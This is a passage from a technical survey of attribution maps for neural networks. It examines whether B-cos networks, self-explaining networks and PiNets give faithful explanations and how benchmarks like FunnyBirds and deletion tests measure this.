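*How to Probe* shows that two classifiers can make identical predictions but get very different explanations. Its experiments train a new last layer (a "probe") on the frozen features of a trained network. A linear probe computes each logit as w_c·a, where w_c is the weight vector for class c and a is the list of features for the image. Adding the same vector Δw to the weights of every class shifts all the logits by Δw·a, which a softmax ignores, so the predictions don't change. When layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explained the class "bighorn" on the same mosaic for two probes that differed only in this way, it put 65.7% of the positive contribution in the correct cell for one probe and 11.9% for the other.

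Cross-entropy, the usual loss for softmax classifiers, has the same value for all these probes. The paper therefore compares probes trained with cross-entropy to probes trained with binary cross-entropy. The table gives localisation scores in the grid pointing game for ResNet-50 networks. The methods DINO, MoCo v2 and BYOL learn features from unlabelled pictures.

| Network and map | Earlier training | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Change in accuracy |
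|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, own map | labelled images | 15% | 87% | +1.3 |
| B-cos, own map | DINO | 43% | 80% | −1.3 |
| B-cos, own map | MoCo v2 | 48% | 81% | −0.9 |
| B-cos, own map | BYOL | 43% | 71% | −0.2 |
| Ordinary, LRP | labelled images | 9% | 32% | +0.1 |
| Ordinary, LRP | DINO | 52% | 92% | −0.6 |
| Ordinary, LRP | MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% | −0.6 |
| Ordinary, LRP | BYOL | 48% | 66% | −0.8 |

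A B-cos network's map can therefore do little better than chance, even though all layers before the last stay the same and accuracy differs by only about a point. B-cos units alone do not guarantee a well-placed map, because the loss also matters. For ordinary networks, the choice of loss did not reliably help input times gradient or Grad-CAM, and deletion tests gave mixed results for methods other than LRP.

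Binary cross-entropy mostly improves how well the maps distinguish between classes. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images and explained with CGW1, an attention-based method, it raised the score on mosaics by 15.7 points, but raised the share of the map inside boxes drawn around the objects by only 1.1 to 1.8 points, depending on the size of the boxes included. A shared shift would produce this pattern because it adds the same contributions to every class's map. These contributions lower the score on mosaics, but in a photograph of a single object they may well lie on the object.

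The shift probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the probes trained with different losses are different classifiers, not shifted copies of each other. We could test this directly by subtracting the mean map from the cross-entropy maps and measuring how much of the gap closes.

The design of the probe also affects localisation. Replacing the linear probe on an ordinary DINO network with three B-cos layers raised the localisation of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%, and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Probes with several ordinary layers also improved accuracy but often lowered localisation.

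### How downsampling produces grids

The grid patterns have a different cause. Böhle and colleagues noticed them in the maps of B-cos ResNets and attributed them to downsampling, in which some layers of a convolutional network reduce the image's width and height, often by moving their filter two positions at a time instead of one.

We can see the effect in a single row of positions. Suppose a layer keeps every second value and the rest of the network multiplies each kept value by 1. In terms of the original row, the linear map is then

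1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

Half of the positions get no weight, regardless of their content. Real filters are usually wider than their step, so they rarely skip positions. But a filter three positions wide that moves two at a time covers every second position twice and the others once, which also makes the map uneven. In two dimensions, the uneven weights form a grid.

Skipping values also makes fine patterns look like coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. If the row contains the stripes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the layer keeps 1, 1, 1, as it would for an evenly bright row. If the stripes move by one position, it keeps 0, 0, 0.

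Blurring the row before skipping values solves both problems. Suppose each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Away from the ends of the row, a kept position then has a weight of ½. A skipped position contributes ¼ through each of its two neighbours, so its weight is also ½. The map is therefore even, and the stripes give 0.5 wherever they start. A blur is a weighted sum, so it becomes part of W(x) and the map stays exact.

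Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025) used this remedy in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*. They applied each filter at every position, then downsampled with either BlurPool, which blurs the image first, or FLCPooling, which removes high-frequency detail. The grids disappeared from the example maps. For a B-cos ResNet-50 trained without data augmentation, the share of positive contribution inside the boxes around pneumonia rose from 11.2% to 21.5% with BlurPool and to 28.3% with FLCPooling.

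These gains did not hold up well in a later version of the same paper, the X-ray study in the previous section. That version used a different training setup, with 15 training runs per network, and replaced FLCPooling with a related method, ASAP. In the table, "share" is the percentage of positive contribution inside the boxes, and "overlap" is the shared area of map and box, measured as in the previous section. RSNA contains pneumonia cases, and VinBig contains 14 kinds of chest abnormality.

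| Data and B-cos network | Share: standard | BlurPool | ASAP | Overlap: standard | BlurPool | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA, ResNet-50 | 24.1 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| RSNA, ConvNeXt-base | 18.6 | 20.1 | 21.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| VinBig, ResNet-50 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| VinBig, ConvNeXt-tiny | 12.3 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| VinBig, ConvNeXt-base | 13.2 | 16.2 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
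| VinBig, DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The overlap improved in 11 of the 12 comparisons, while the share improved in eight and fell in four. This is roughly what we expect from filling in a grid. A grid that marks one pixel in four can't overlap with a box by more than 25%, even if it lies entirely inside the box. Filling the gaps raises the overlap but does not move the contributions from the wrong part of the chest to the right one.

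On X-rays, B-cos networks with standard downsampling were about as accurate as ordinary ones. With light variation in the training images, a B-cos ResNet-50 reached 83.9% on the pneumonia data and an ordinary one reached 84.2%. Anti-aliasing slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, where the later version reports one training run per network. The B-cos ResNet-50 fell from 72.2% to 71.3% with BlurPool and 70.7% with ASAP, and DenseNet-121 fell from 66.8% to 65.8% with either method.

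The old maps were not wrong about the network, although Kleinmann and colleagues describe the new ones as more faithful. A standard B-cos network gives neighbouring pixels unequal weight, and its output can change when the whole image moves by one pixel. Smoothing the map afterwards would hide the grid without fixing that weakness. Still, a radiologist who sees a blank spot between two grid lines could think the network found that tissue unimportant, when the spot is blank only because of where it falls in the filter's steps.

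## Is an exact linear summary also the reason for the decision?

A map made of border strips or grid lines can be exact because the equation y = W(x)x puts very few conditions on a map. If V is any matrix for which Vx = 0, then

(W(x) + V)x = W(x)x + Vx = y

so W(x) + V is exact too. For each class, a single equation has to hold for a whole row of weights. In a B-cos network that receives 224 by 224 pixels with six values each, that row has 301,056 weights. Someone could choose nearly all of them freely and still reproduce the logit by adjusting the rest.

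### Two exact maps of one unit

The choice of map can matter a lot, as the B-cos unit from the earlier worked example shows. For the input x = (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, 0) and B = 2, its output is 0.36. The B-cos map treats the cosine as a fixed number, so the two pixels contribute 0.36 and 0.

But the cosine itself depends on both pixels. Written out for a positive first pixel, the unit computes

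output = x₁² / √(x₁² + x₂²)

The second pixel appears only in the denominator, so increasing its value lowers the output. The gradient includes this effect, so multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives a different map from the exact linear summary.

| Map | Weights | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos map | 0.6, 0 | 0.36, 0 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.984, −0.288 | 0.5904, −0.2304 | 0.36 |

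Both maps are exact. The difference between their weights, (0.384, −0.288), could be a row of V, since its product with x is zero. Only the second map shows that the second pixel lowers the output. Setting that pixel to zero raises the output from 0.36 to 0.6.

The B-cos map is more accurate for the first pixel. Setting that pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.36, exactly its contribution in the B-cos map, while the gradient map overstates the effect. No exact map could match both pixels' effects, because they are 0.36 and −0.24, which sum to 0.12, while the contributions in an exact map must sum to 0.36.

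One reason to hold the cosine fixed is that each layer then becomes a matrix of learned weights, scaled down where they fit the input badly. Böhle and colleagues value the resulting map because it reflects the weights that best match the image. The other reason is that the gradient map is not always exact. Suppose a network without biases contains a layer that divides by the spread of the current image's activity. Doubling every pixel value then leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient's contributions sum to zero, whatever the logit is. Treating the divisor as a fixed number avoids this.

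Böhle and colleagues also compared the two kinds of map on the same B-cos networks, and the B-cos map localised much better in the grid pointing game. This is a good reason to find it more readable, but it is not evidence that it describes the network's dependence on the pixels more accurately. In the worked example, the B-cos map looks cleaner partly because it leaves out a pixel that affects the output.

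### Exact maps of ordinary language models

Holding factors fixed also gives nearly exact linear maps for networks that were not designed for it. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for language models from several families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, without retraining them. The method freezes the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the non-linear part of each activation function. This leaves one matrix per input word or word fragment. With 32-bit arithmetic, the matrices reproduced the model's output vector to about one part in a million.

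One of these activation functions, Swish, multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. For an input of 2, the sigmoid is about 0.88 and the output is about 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid at this value gives a linear weight that reproduces the output exactly. For an input of 3, the same weight gives about 2.64, but the true output is about 2.86.

Golden reports that the linear map reproduces the output only for the exact text it was computed from, not for nearby inputs. The ordinary gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the input but does not reproduce the output. In a ReLU network without biases, a single matrix does both within each linear region, but most other networks require a choice between the two.

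Even a large language model has a nearly exact map, so exactness can't be what makes the maps of B-cos networks special. Wang and colleagues also treat readability as part of the problem. In their example, an ordinary BERT model correctly classifies a harmless text as not toxic, although its map counts the word "funny" against that answer. They call this explanation unfaithful. The map is incomplete because it omits the model's bias terms, but the negative score for "funny" could still be correct, since a model can reach the right answer while counting a harmless word as evidence against it.

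### Coefficients that depend on the rest of the image

Unlike the weights of a linear classifier, those in W(x) can change with any part of the image. This is a more serious problem than the choice between two maps, because a contribution map can highlight the object while the decision depends on the background.

Consider an invented classifier that recognises a cat only if there is a litter box in the picture. Let "cat" and "box" each be 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is absent:

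logit = 6 × box × cat

We can read 6 × box as the coefficient of the cat. The cat then contributes 6 and the box contributes nothing, so the map is exact and lies entirely on the cat. But without the box, both the coefficient and the logit drop to zero. The formula is symmetrical, so two other readings are just as exact.

| Reading | Cat | Litter box | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box sets the coefficient of the cat | 6 | 0 | 6 |
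| The cat sets the coefficient of the box | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal shares | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Attention layers contain products of this kind. They multiply the content of each patch by an attention weight that depends on the other patches. If a litter box raises the attention weights on the cat patches, a map that treats those weights as fixed attributes their effect to the cat. The map includes the effect of the high weights but doesn't show that the litter box raised them.

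### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to make changing coefficients behave more like those of a real linear model. Their networks compute

f(x) = θ(x)·h(x)

where h(x) is a short list of features and θ(x) a list of coefficients. Both can come from neural networks. In the simplest version the features are the raw inputs, so h(x) = x and θ(x) plays the part of a row of W(x). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that without further constraints this formula is "surely no more interpretable" than any other deep network.

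*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with tabular data in which the true formula is x₁ + 3x₂, so the answer for the input (2, 4) is 14. The network could output the correct coefficients, (1, 3), or it could output (7, 0), which also gives 14. Training compares only the answer with the target, so both pairs get the same loss.

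Penalizing the total size of the coefficients, a common way to keep explanations short, can make this problem worse. The true coefficients have a total size of 4. The coefficients (0, 3.5) also give 14 but have a total size of only 3.5, so they receive a lower penalty even though they drop the first input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's remedy is a penalty for coefficients that differ from the gradient. For h(x) = x it is

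penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

If the penalty is zero, each coefficient gives the true effect of a small change in its input. For the B-cos unit above, the penalty would be 0.48, the length of (0.384, −0.288). For the litter-box classifier when the cat gets all the credit, it would be 6, because the gradient is (6, 6) and the coefficients are (6, 0).

Hammer and colleagues think the gradient is too noisy for this purpose and takes too much computation during training. They instead require the coefficients for one data point to predict the network's output at nearby points. In a simulation, they compared the coefficients at one point with the true effects.

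| | True formula | Size penalty only | With nearby points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant term | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Test error | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

Without the extra requirement, the network predicted well, but its coefficients were close to zero and the constant term supplied nearly the whole prediction. Someone reading the coefficients would conclude that neither input mattered. B-cos networks have no constant term, although the image border played a similar role in some of them.

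Agreement with the gradient doesn't make a map readable, since every ReLU network without biases already has it (except at the exact points where a unit switches). It also covers only small changes. Suppose the classifier takes the smaller of the two values instead of their product:

logit = 6 × min(cat, box)

A small ReLU network without biases can compute this. With cat = 0.9 and box = 1, the logit is 5.4 and the gradient is (6, 0). The map that attributes the whole logit to the cat is exact and incurs no penalty, because making the box slightly fainter doesn't change the logit. But removing the box reduces the logit to zero.

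On handwritten digits, the penalty lowered the accuracy of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's networks only slightly, from 99.11% to 98.7% at its strongest setting. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 78.56%, far below the 92% to 94% of the later B-cos networks. The network's explanations changed less between similar inputs than those of LIME, Integrated Gradients and other post-hoc methods.

That comparison is less convincing with learned features, because the stability score divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the features. If a tiny alteration of the image changes the features a lot, the score can still be good. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) altered a picture of a 9 so that its learned features resembled those of a 2, while the network still predicted "9". The coefficients hardly changed, as the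 penalty is meant to ensure, but people would see an explanation that suits a 2.

The alterations could reach 0.3 per pixel, which is quite visible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues designed a different attack for a second network. Its coefficients never change, so it meets the stability condition perfectly, but this does not help if the features they multiply are unstable. The network compares each picture with learned examples, and after the attack a digit could be closest to examples of the wrong digit although the prediction stayed the same.

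### PiNets and the second look

Lobet and Chiaromonte object that self-explaining networks combine two black boxes. An ordinary classifier already ends with a weighted sum of learned features, and a self-explaining network makes the weights of that sum hard to understand as well. Their own design, the PiNet (pointwise-interpretable network), uses features chosen by a person and learns only the coefficients. It works in four steps:

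1. An encoder turns the image into internal features, as in an ordinary classifier.
2. A decoder turns these features into a map with one coefficient per pixel.
3. The "second look" multiplies each coefficient by the value of its pixel.
4. An aggregator adds up the products and may rescale and shift the sum:

logit = a + b × (π₁(x)z₁ + π₂(x)z₂ + …)

Here π(x) is the map of coefficients, and z is the chosen features, in this case the pixels. The contributions alone do not sum to the logit because there is also a bias term, a. It is the same for every image and easy to state next to the map.

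The design follows from Lobet and Chiaromonte's definition of explanatory alignment, which requires that the coefficients be part of the model, that they produce the prediction directly through a simple operation, and that the features they multiply be fully interpretable. It is debatable whether pixels meet the last condition. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had moved to learned features because people recognise images by strokes and shapes and rarely by single pixels.

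Explanatory alignment is one of four criteria that Lobet and Chiaromonte propose under the name MARS. They illustrate them with the photograph of a cat and a litter box:

- Meaningful: the map picks out the relevant signal, here the cat.
- Aligned: the map directly underlies the prediction.
- Robust: the map does not depend on context, so it stays the same without the litter box.
- Sufficient: the parts of the picture that the map keeps are enough to recover the prediction.

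They treat all four as aspects of faithfulness, but the first is object alignment, which a faithful map can lack (see the first section). Robustness and sufficiency are closer to faithfulness because they concern what happens when the context is removed. The hypothetical litter-box classifier would fail on sufficiency because it gives a logit of zero to a picture that keeps only the cat.

### Finding triangles

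A map can satisfy explanatory alignment and still explain nothing. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, each with the value 0.5, and b = 1 and a = −25. If the encoder detects a triangle, the decoder can set every coefficient to 0.9, which gives a logit of 45 − 25 = 20. Otherwise, it can set every coefficient to 0.1, which gives a logit of 5 − 25 = −20. The map directly produces the right answer, but it is equally bright everywhere, and the encoder did the detection.

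Lobet and Chiaromonte observed this kind of failure in an experiment with artificial images called ToyShapes. Each quadrant of an image may contain a square, a circle or a triangle, in various sizes and shades of grey. The network has to report whether the image contains a triangle. For each type of PiNet, Lobet and Chiaromonte trained 30 networks on newly generated sets of 1,000 images, using a fifth of each set for validation.

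Each map's score is the product of two averages: the share of the triangles' pixels that the map marks and the share of the other pixels that it leaves unmarked. A map with the same value t everywhere scores t × (1 − t), which is at most 0.25.

| PiNet | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive decoder | a simple layer that ignores spatial layout | accurate predictions, maps close to chance |
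| Default | a convolutional decoder that builds up the map step by step | maps that follow the triangles |
| Feedback | a penalty if the map changes when the network sees only what the map keeps | much smaller losses on filtered images |
| Ensemble | the combined maps of ten default PiNets | more stable maps, much smaller losses on filtered images |
| Strong supervision | 25 maps with the triangles marked | nearly perfect maps |

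The last row is striking because only 25 images, about 3% of the training examples, were marked. But its maps are good partly because the network learned from those marks, so they reveal less about what training on classification alone produces.

The naive decoder's result is the most useful one for judging explanatory alignment as a criterion. All the PiNets satisfy it, yet their maps range from useless to nearly perfect. Lobet and Chiaromonte conclude that a suitable decoder makes meaningful maps a condition for accurate predictions. Their experiment shows that such maps emerged in this task, but it doesn't show that they had to, since a convolutional decoder could in principle also learn to brighten the whole map.

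Robustness and sufficiency were tested by multiplying each image by its map and classifying the result again. Accuracy fell less for PiNets than for an ordinary network given images filtered with Grad-CAM, and it fell least for the feedback and ensemble versions. The feedback version had an advantage because its training included images filtered this way.

The ToyShapes experiment compared PiNets only with Grad-CAM, so it does not show how they compare with B-cos maps. On the raw maps, all PiNets except the naive version clearly beat Grad-CAM. The gap largely disappeared when Lobet and Chiaromonte converted the maps to black and white using the threshold that worked best on the test images. PiNets then needed feedback, an ensemble or marked images to match Grad-CAM. PiNets were easier to use without marked images to tune the threshold, because a wider range of thresholds gave good maps. They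 took about twice as long to train.

The images are also too simple to show whether a PiNet's explanation would leave out its dependence on the background. They contain triangles on a plain background, with nothing like the snow behind a wolf.

### Mapping floods from a count

Lobet and Chiaromonte's second experiment used real satellite images from the Sen1Floods11 collection to compare two networks with the same encoder and decoder. The first, SegNet, learned from maps in which people had marked the water. The second, a PiNet, learned only from the number of pixels in each category, such as water and dry land, without their locations. The table reports overlap, measured as in the X-ray study.

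| Measure | SegNet | PiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, water | 0.332 | 0.256 |
| Share of water found | 0.904 | 0.802 |
| Overlap, no water | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Share of dry land found | 0.940 | 0.959 |
| Average error in the water count, pixels | 2,582 | 1,110 |

The PiNet found most of the water, which is a good result for a network that was not trained to locate it, although its map was less precise than SegNet's. It was better at counting, the task it was trained for.

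The flood-counting result probably has little bearing on classification, because a count of flooded pixels is a sum over pixels, unlike a label such as "cat". For this task, each coefficient almost has to be near 1 on water and near 0 elsewhere. The network also used a "soft" second look, which replaces the pixel values with ones, so its output is the sum of the coefficients. The encoder started with trained weights from a large model for satellite images, which must have helped both networks.

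### The dispute over B-cos networks

Lobet and Chiaromonte do not accept that B-cos networks meet their definition. A PiNet multiplies the coefficients by the pixels in its last step, whereas a B-cos network uses the pixels directly only in its first layer and works with internal features after that. W(x) appears only when all the layers are multiplied together afterwards. In their terms, the second look takes place in the first layer, so the map does not immediately precede the prediction.

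The order of the steps doesn't affect what the decision depends on, although the objection is correct about that order. We could build a network that first computes the W(x) of a B-cos network and then, in its last step, multiplies it by the image. This network would satisfy the condition of immediate precedence, but it would give the same logits and the same map as the original for every image, and would depend on the litter box just as much.

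A PiNet computes its linear map as a separate step, and this determines which of the many exact maps counts as the explanation. For a B-cos network, the choice depends on the convention of holding the cosines fixed.

In May 2026, Groß and colleagues in effect answered the objection. They argue that the link between high outputs and aligned weights, described earlier, gives the contributions in a B-cos network meaning "beyond formal exactness". If they are right, the map shows the patterns the network has learned to respond to, regardless of where in the network the multiplication takes place.

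Researchers tested B-cos versions of graph neural networks, which classify sets of connected points, such as the atoms in a molecule. In one task, the class depended on which halogen atoms a molecule had and on their positions around a ring, so the researchers knew which eight atoms mattered. Across the synthetic and chemical tasks with known answers, the B-cos maps matched the parts that determined the class better than Integrated Gradients and two methods designed for graphs did. Such tasks provide better evidence than photographs because the researchers control what determines the class. But a network can still get the class right from other clues, and then even a map that matched the known parts perfectly would not show what the network used.

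Alignment narrows the choice of map, since each layer's weights must be the learned weights multiplied by numbers between 0 and 1. But it doesn't guarantee that a pixel with no contribution is unimportant. A B-cos network with two pixels, two layers and B = 2 shows this. The first layer has units with weights along (1, 0) and (1, −1), and the unit in the second layer has weights along (1, −1). The first pixel stands for the cat and the second for the litter box.

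| Cat | Litter box | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

For the picture with both the cat and the box, the B-cos map gives the cat a contribution of 0.35 and the box a contribution of zero. Yet removing the box lowers the logit by 0.24, while removing the cat lowers it by only 0.10. The box matters because it sets the output of the second unit in the first layer to zero, and that unit would otherwise lower the logit. A unit with zero output adds nothing to W(x), so the map doesn't show this effect. Gradient times input does no better, giving 0.53 to the cat and −0.18 to the box.

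Groß and colleagues' argument is about high outputs, and this logit is less than a fifth of 2, the maximum for this picture. But at the maximum, the map would be useless, because every unit's weights in a fully connected B-cos network would lie along its input, and W(x) would be a rescaled copy of the image. Each pixel's contribution would be proportional to its squared value, as in the invented map that looks the same for every network.

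## Do the maps predict what happens when the image is changed?

In the litter-box network, the B-cos map was exact and gave the box a contribution of zero, yet removing the box lowered the logit by 0.24. We found the problem only by changing the picture, and researchers test real networks the same way.

If W(x) stayed fixed when we set some pixels to zero, the logit would fall by exactly those pixels' contributions. But W(x) changes with the image. If x′ is the altered image, the drop in the logit has two parts:

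W(x)x − W(x′)x′ = W(x)(x − x′) + [W(x) − W(x′)]x′

The first part is the contribution of the deleted pixels, which the map shows. The second part comes from the new weights on the remaining pixels, and the map of the original image contains no information about it. For the litter box, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.24. A map predicts the effect of a deletion well only if the second part is small.

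### Deleting and inserting pixels

The usual deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels or patches of an image by their score in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a neutral value, such as black, and record the probability of the class.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the image deleted, and measure the area under the curve.

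A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. *Less is More* (2025) uses both scores and argues for using such measures, rather than human judgement, to decide whether an explanation shows what influenced the model.

Suppose a picture has three patches, showing a cat's head, its body and a wall. The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.7 without the body, 0.4 without the head and 0.1 without either. Removing the wall changes none of these probabilities.

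| Ranking | Probabilities during deletion | Area | Probabilities during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, wall | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Wall, body, head | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.33 |

The first ranking scores better on both tests here, but the two tests often give conflicting results. If the classifier could recognise the cat from either the head or the body alone, deleting the head would change the probability little, but inserting it would raise the probability at once. *EvalAttAI* (2023) compared explanation methods on three kinds of network and found that the methods ranked best by deletion could be the worst by insertion, and vice versa.

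Maser and colleagues ran a deletion test on the B-cos transformers they had made with ALOE, setting blocks of 16 by 16 pixels to zero, starting with the highest-ranked. The probability fell faster with the B-cos map than with AttnLRP or Integrated Gradients, for both DINOv3 and SigLIP2. On SigLIP2, however, LIME did best. The test suits LIME, which also builds its explanations by covering parts of the picture. People liked LIME's heatmaps least in the preference study on DINOv3, so a heatmap that does well in a deletion test may not appeal to people.

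The post-hoc methods in this comparison seem to explain the original models, while the B-cos map explains the student. If so, the test compares networks as well as maps. A network that loses confidence quickly whatever we delete will have a steep curve even if its map is poor. In an earlier test of transformers, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele tried to limit this problem by using only the 250 images that the network classified correctly with the most confidence, but those images may not be typical.

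*How to Probe* also includes deletion tests on B-cos networks. Training the last layer with binary cross-entropy instead of cross-entropy improved the results more consistently for these networks than for ordinary ones, although cross-entropy worked better with Grad-CAM rankings.

The language-model version of B-cos did well on two related tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the most important words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. Wang and colleagues report that B-cos explanations beat the strongest post-hoc methods on ordinary models by an average of 14.63 points in comprehensiveness. The B-cos sufficiency scores were negative, so the model was more confident with only the important words than with the full text.

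### Birds with removable parts

A photograph with black squares in it looks like nothing in the training data. If the probability falls, the cause may be the loss of important information or the unfamiliar squares themselves. B-cos networks have a further problem because they use six colour values for each pixel. A black pixel has the values (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so it can still contribute to the logit. The map's contributions describe a change to six zeros, which no real colour has.

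*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids unnatural images by using computer-rendered birds. The birds belong to 50 artificial species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The renderer can leave out a wing and draw what would be behind it. Half of the training images also had parts removed at random, so a test image of a bird without a wing resembles images the classifiers were trained on. For training images with missing parts, every species that fitted the remaining parts counted as a correct answer.

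The main test ranks the parts of an image by how far the logit falls when each is removed in turn, then ranks them again by the sum of the map's scores within each part. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If a map ranks four parts A, B, C, D but their real order of importance is B, C, A, D, the correlation is 0.4, even though the map's top part is really third.

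Hesse and colleagues rescale the correlation to run from 0 to 1, so their published score of 0.69 for the B-cos network corresponds to a correlation of 0.38. The best post-hoc method on an ordinary ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients, reached 0.18. A ResNet-50 without biases, whose linear map is also exact, reached only 0.20. This suggests that exactness alone added little and that the B-cos design helped more.

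But post-hoc methods did better on other kinds of network. Grad-CAM reached 0.50 on VGG-16, and RISE, which covers random areas of the image and records the effect, reached 0.58 on a vision transformer. Maps with this much predictive value therefore don't require a B-cos network.

Among the networks with built-in explanations, BagNet had the highest correlation, 0.52. It classifies small windows of the image separately and combines the results, so its map shows how much each window supported the class. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of the image with learned examples, had a correlation of −0.52. Removing the parts it ranked as important tended to have the least effect.

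The B-cos network also depended more on the background than the other networks. Removing a background object changed its logit by less than 5% in 87% of cases, compared with 98% or more for each of the others. Yet the background contained no information about the species, since a classifier shown only the background did no better than guessing. The B-cos network was also slightly less accurate (96%) than the ordinary ResNet-50, which made almost no mistakes.

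In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) later used the same birds to test a classifier built on a B-cos network. They report a score of 0.72, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. Removing background objects almost never affected the classifier. They suggest that the correlation is not higher because the test adds up the scores within a part without adjusting for its size. For an exact map, though, the unadjusted sum is the right quantity, because it is the drop in the logit that the map predicts when the part is removed.

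Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it satisfies six mathematical axioms, and they also prove that B-cos explanations do. Under one axiom, sensitivity, if an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero score. This is a much weaker requirement than predicting the effect of a deletion. The B-cos unit from the previous section, with input (0.6, 0.8), gives its second pixel a score of zero, although removing that pixel raises the output from 0.36 to 0.6. This doesn't violate the axiom, because with an all-zero baseline the input differs from it in both pixels.

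### Photographs with missing patches

FunnyBirds shows what happens in a simple artificial world. For real photographs, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, took a different approach and taught the classifiers to expect missing patches:

1. Divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches.
2. Train the classifier further on photographs, half of which have one randomly chosen patch replaced by zeros.
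3. On new photographs, delete each patch in turn and record the drop in the logit.
4. Add up the map's scores within each patch of the complete photograph.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the drops and the sums, and average it over all the test photographs.

The classifier is trained and tested on the same mix of whole and damaged photographs. The missing patch is placed at random, so it gives no hint about the class, whereas in DiffROAR the pattern of blank pixels can reveal the object. One trained network can be used to test any number of explanation methods.

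Removing the most damaging patch lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 41.9%. After the extra training, accuracy fell only to 54.0%, and accuracy on whole photographs hardly changed. Part of the original fall therefore probably happened because images with missing patches were unfamiliar to the network, rather than because information was lost. The network may also have learned to rely less on any single patch.

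Grad-CAM had a higher correlation than the best version of Integrated Gradients before the training (0.34 against 0.26), but a slightly lower one afterwards (0.24 against 0.26).

The table shows the correlations from both benchmarks, with the FunnyBirds scores converted to the same scale.

| Network and map | FunnyBirds | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, own map | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, own map | 0.38 | 0.31 |
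| ResNet-50 without biases, own map | 0.20 | – |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, input times gradient | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| ProtoPNet, own map | −0.52 | – |

The B-cos map reached a correlation of 0.31, slightly higher than any post-hoc method on the ordinary ResNet-50. The best of those methods, Integrated Gradients with a different baseline image, reached 0.26. A correlation of 0.31 is still weak for a map that people present as a faithful summary of the decision. It means that removing one patch changes the weights on the remaining patches a lot.

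BagNet does so well because this second part of the drop is small by design. Each of its windows covers only 33 by 33 pixels, and deleting a patch can't affect windows that don't overlap it. The design reduces accuracy. BagNet reaches 68.4% after the extra training, compared with 75.8% for the B-cos network. Among the networks Hesse and colleagues tested, those with more predictive maps tended to be less accurate.

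The B-cos result should be read with caution for two reasons. First, the extra training raised the B-cos network's accuracy with the most damaging patch missing by only 4.1 points, from 34.1% to 38.3%, compared with 12 points for the ordinary ResNet-50. Missing patches may still have confused the B-cos network, which could have lowered its score. Second, neither benchmark reports post-hoc methods on the B-cos network. Integrated Gradients did much better on B-cos networks in the grid pointing game, and the same may happen here. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the map and how much from a network that is easier to explain.

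The test is also coarse, since one of its 16 patches can contain an entire face. When Hesse and colleagues used 64 patches instead, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. The fine detail that makes B-cos pictures attractive is therefore largely untested.

### Why the tests disagree

In the FunnyBirds results, the B-cos map was better at finding parts that the prediction needed, while Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50 was better at finding parts that were enough to support it. When the parts that the explanation marked as important were removed, the prediction changed in 94% of cases for the B-cos network and 88% for the ResNet-50. When only those parts remained, the prediction stayed the same in 88% of cases for the B-cos network and 94% for the ResNet-50.

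Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, provide a way to describe such differences. A test of faithfulness consists of three choices:

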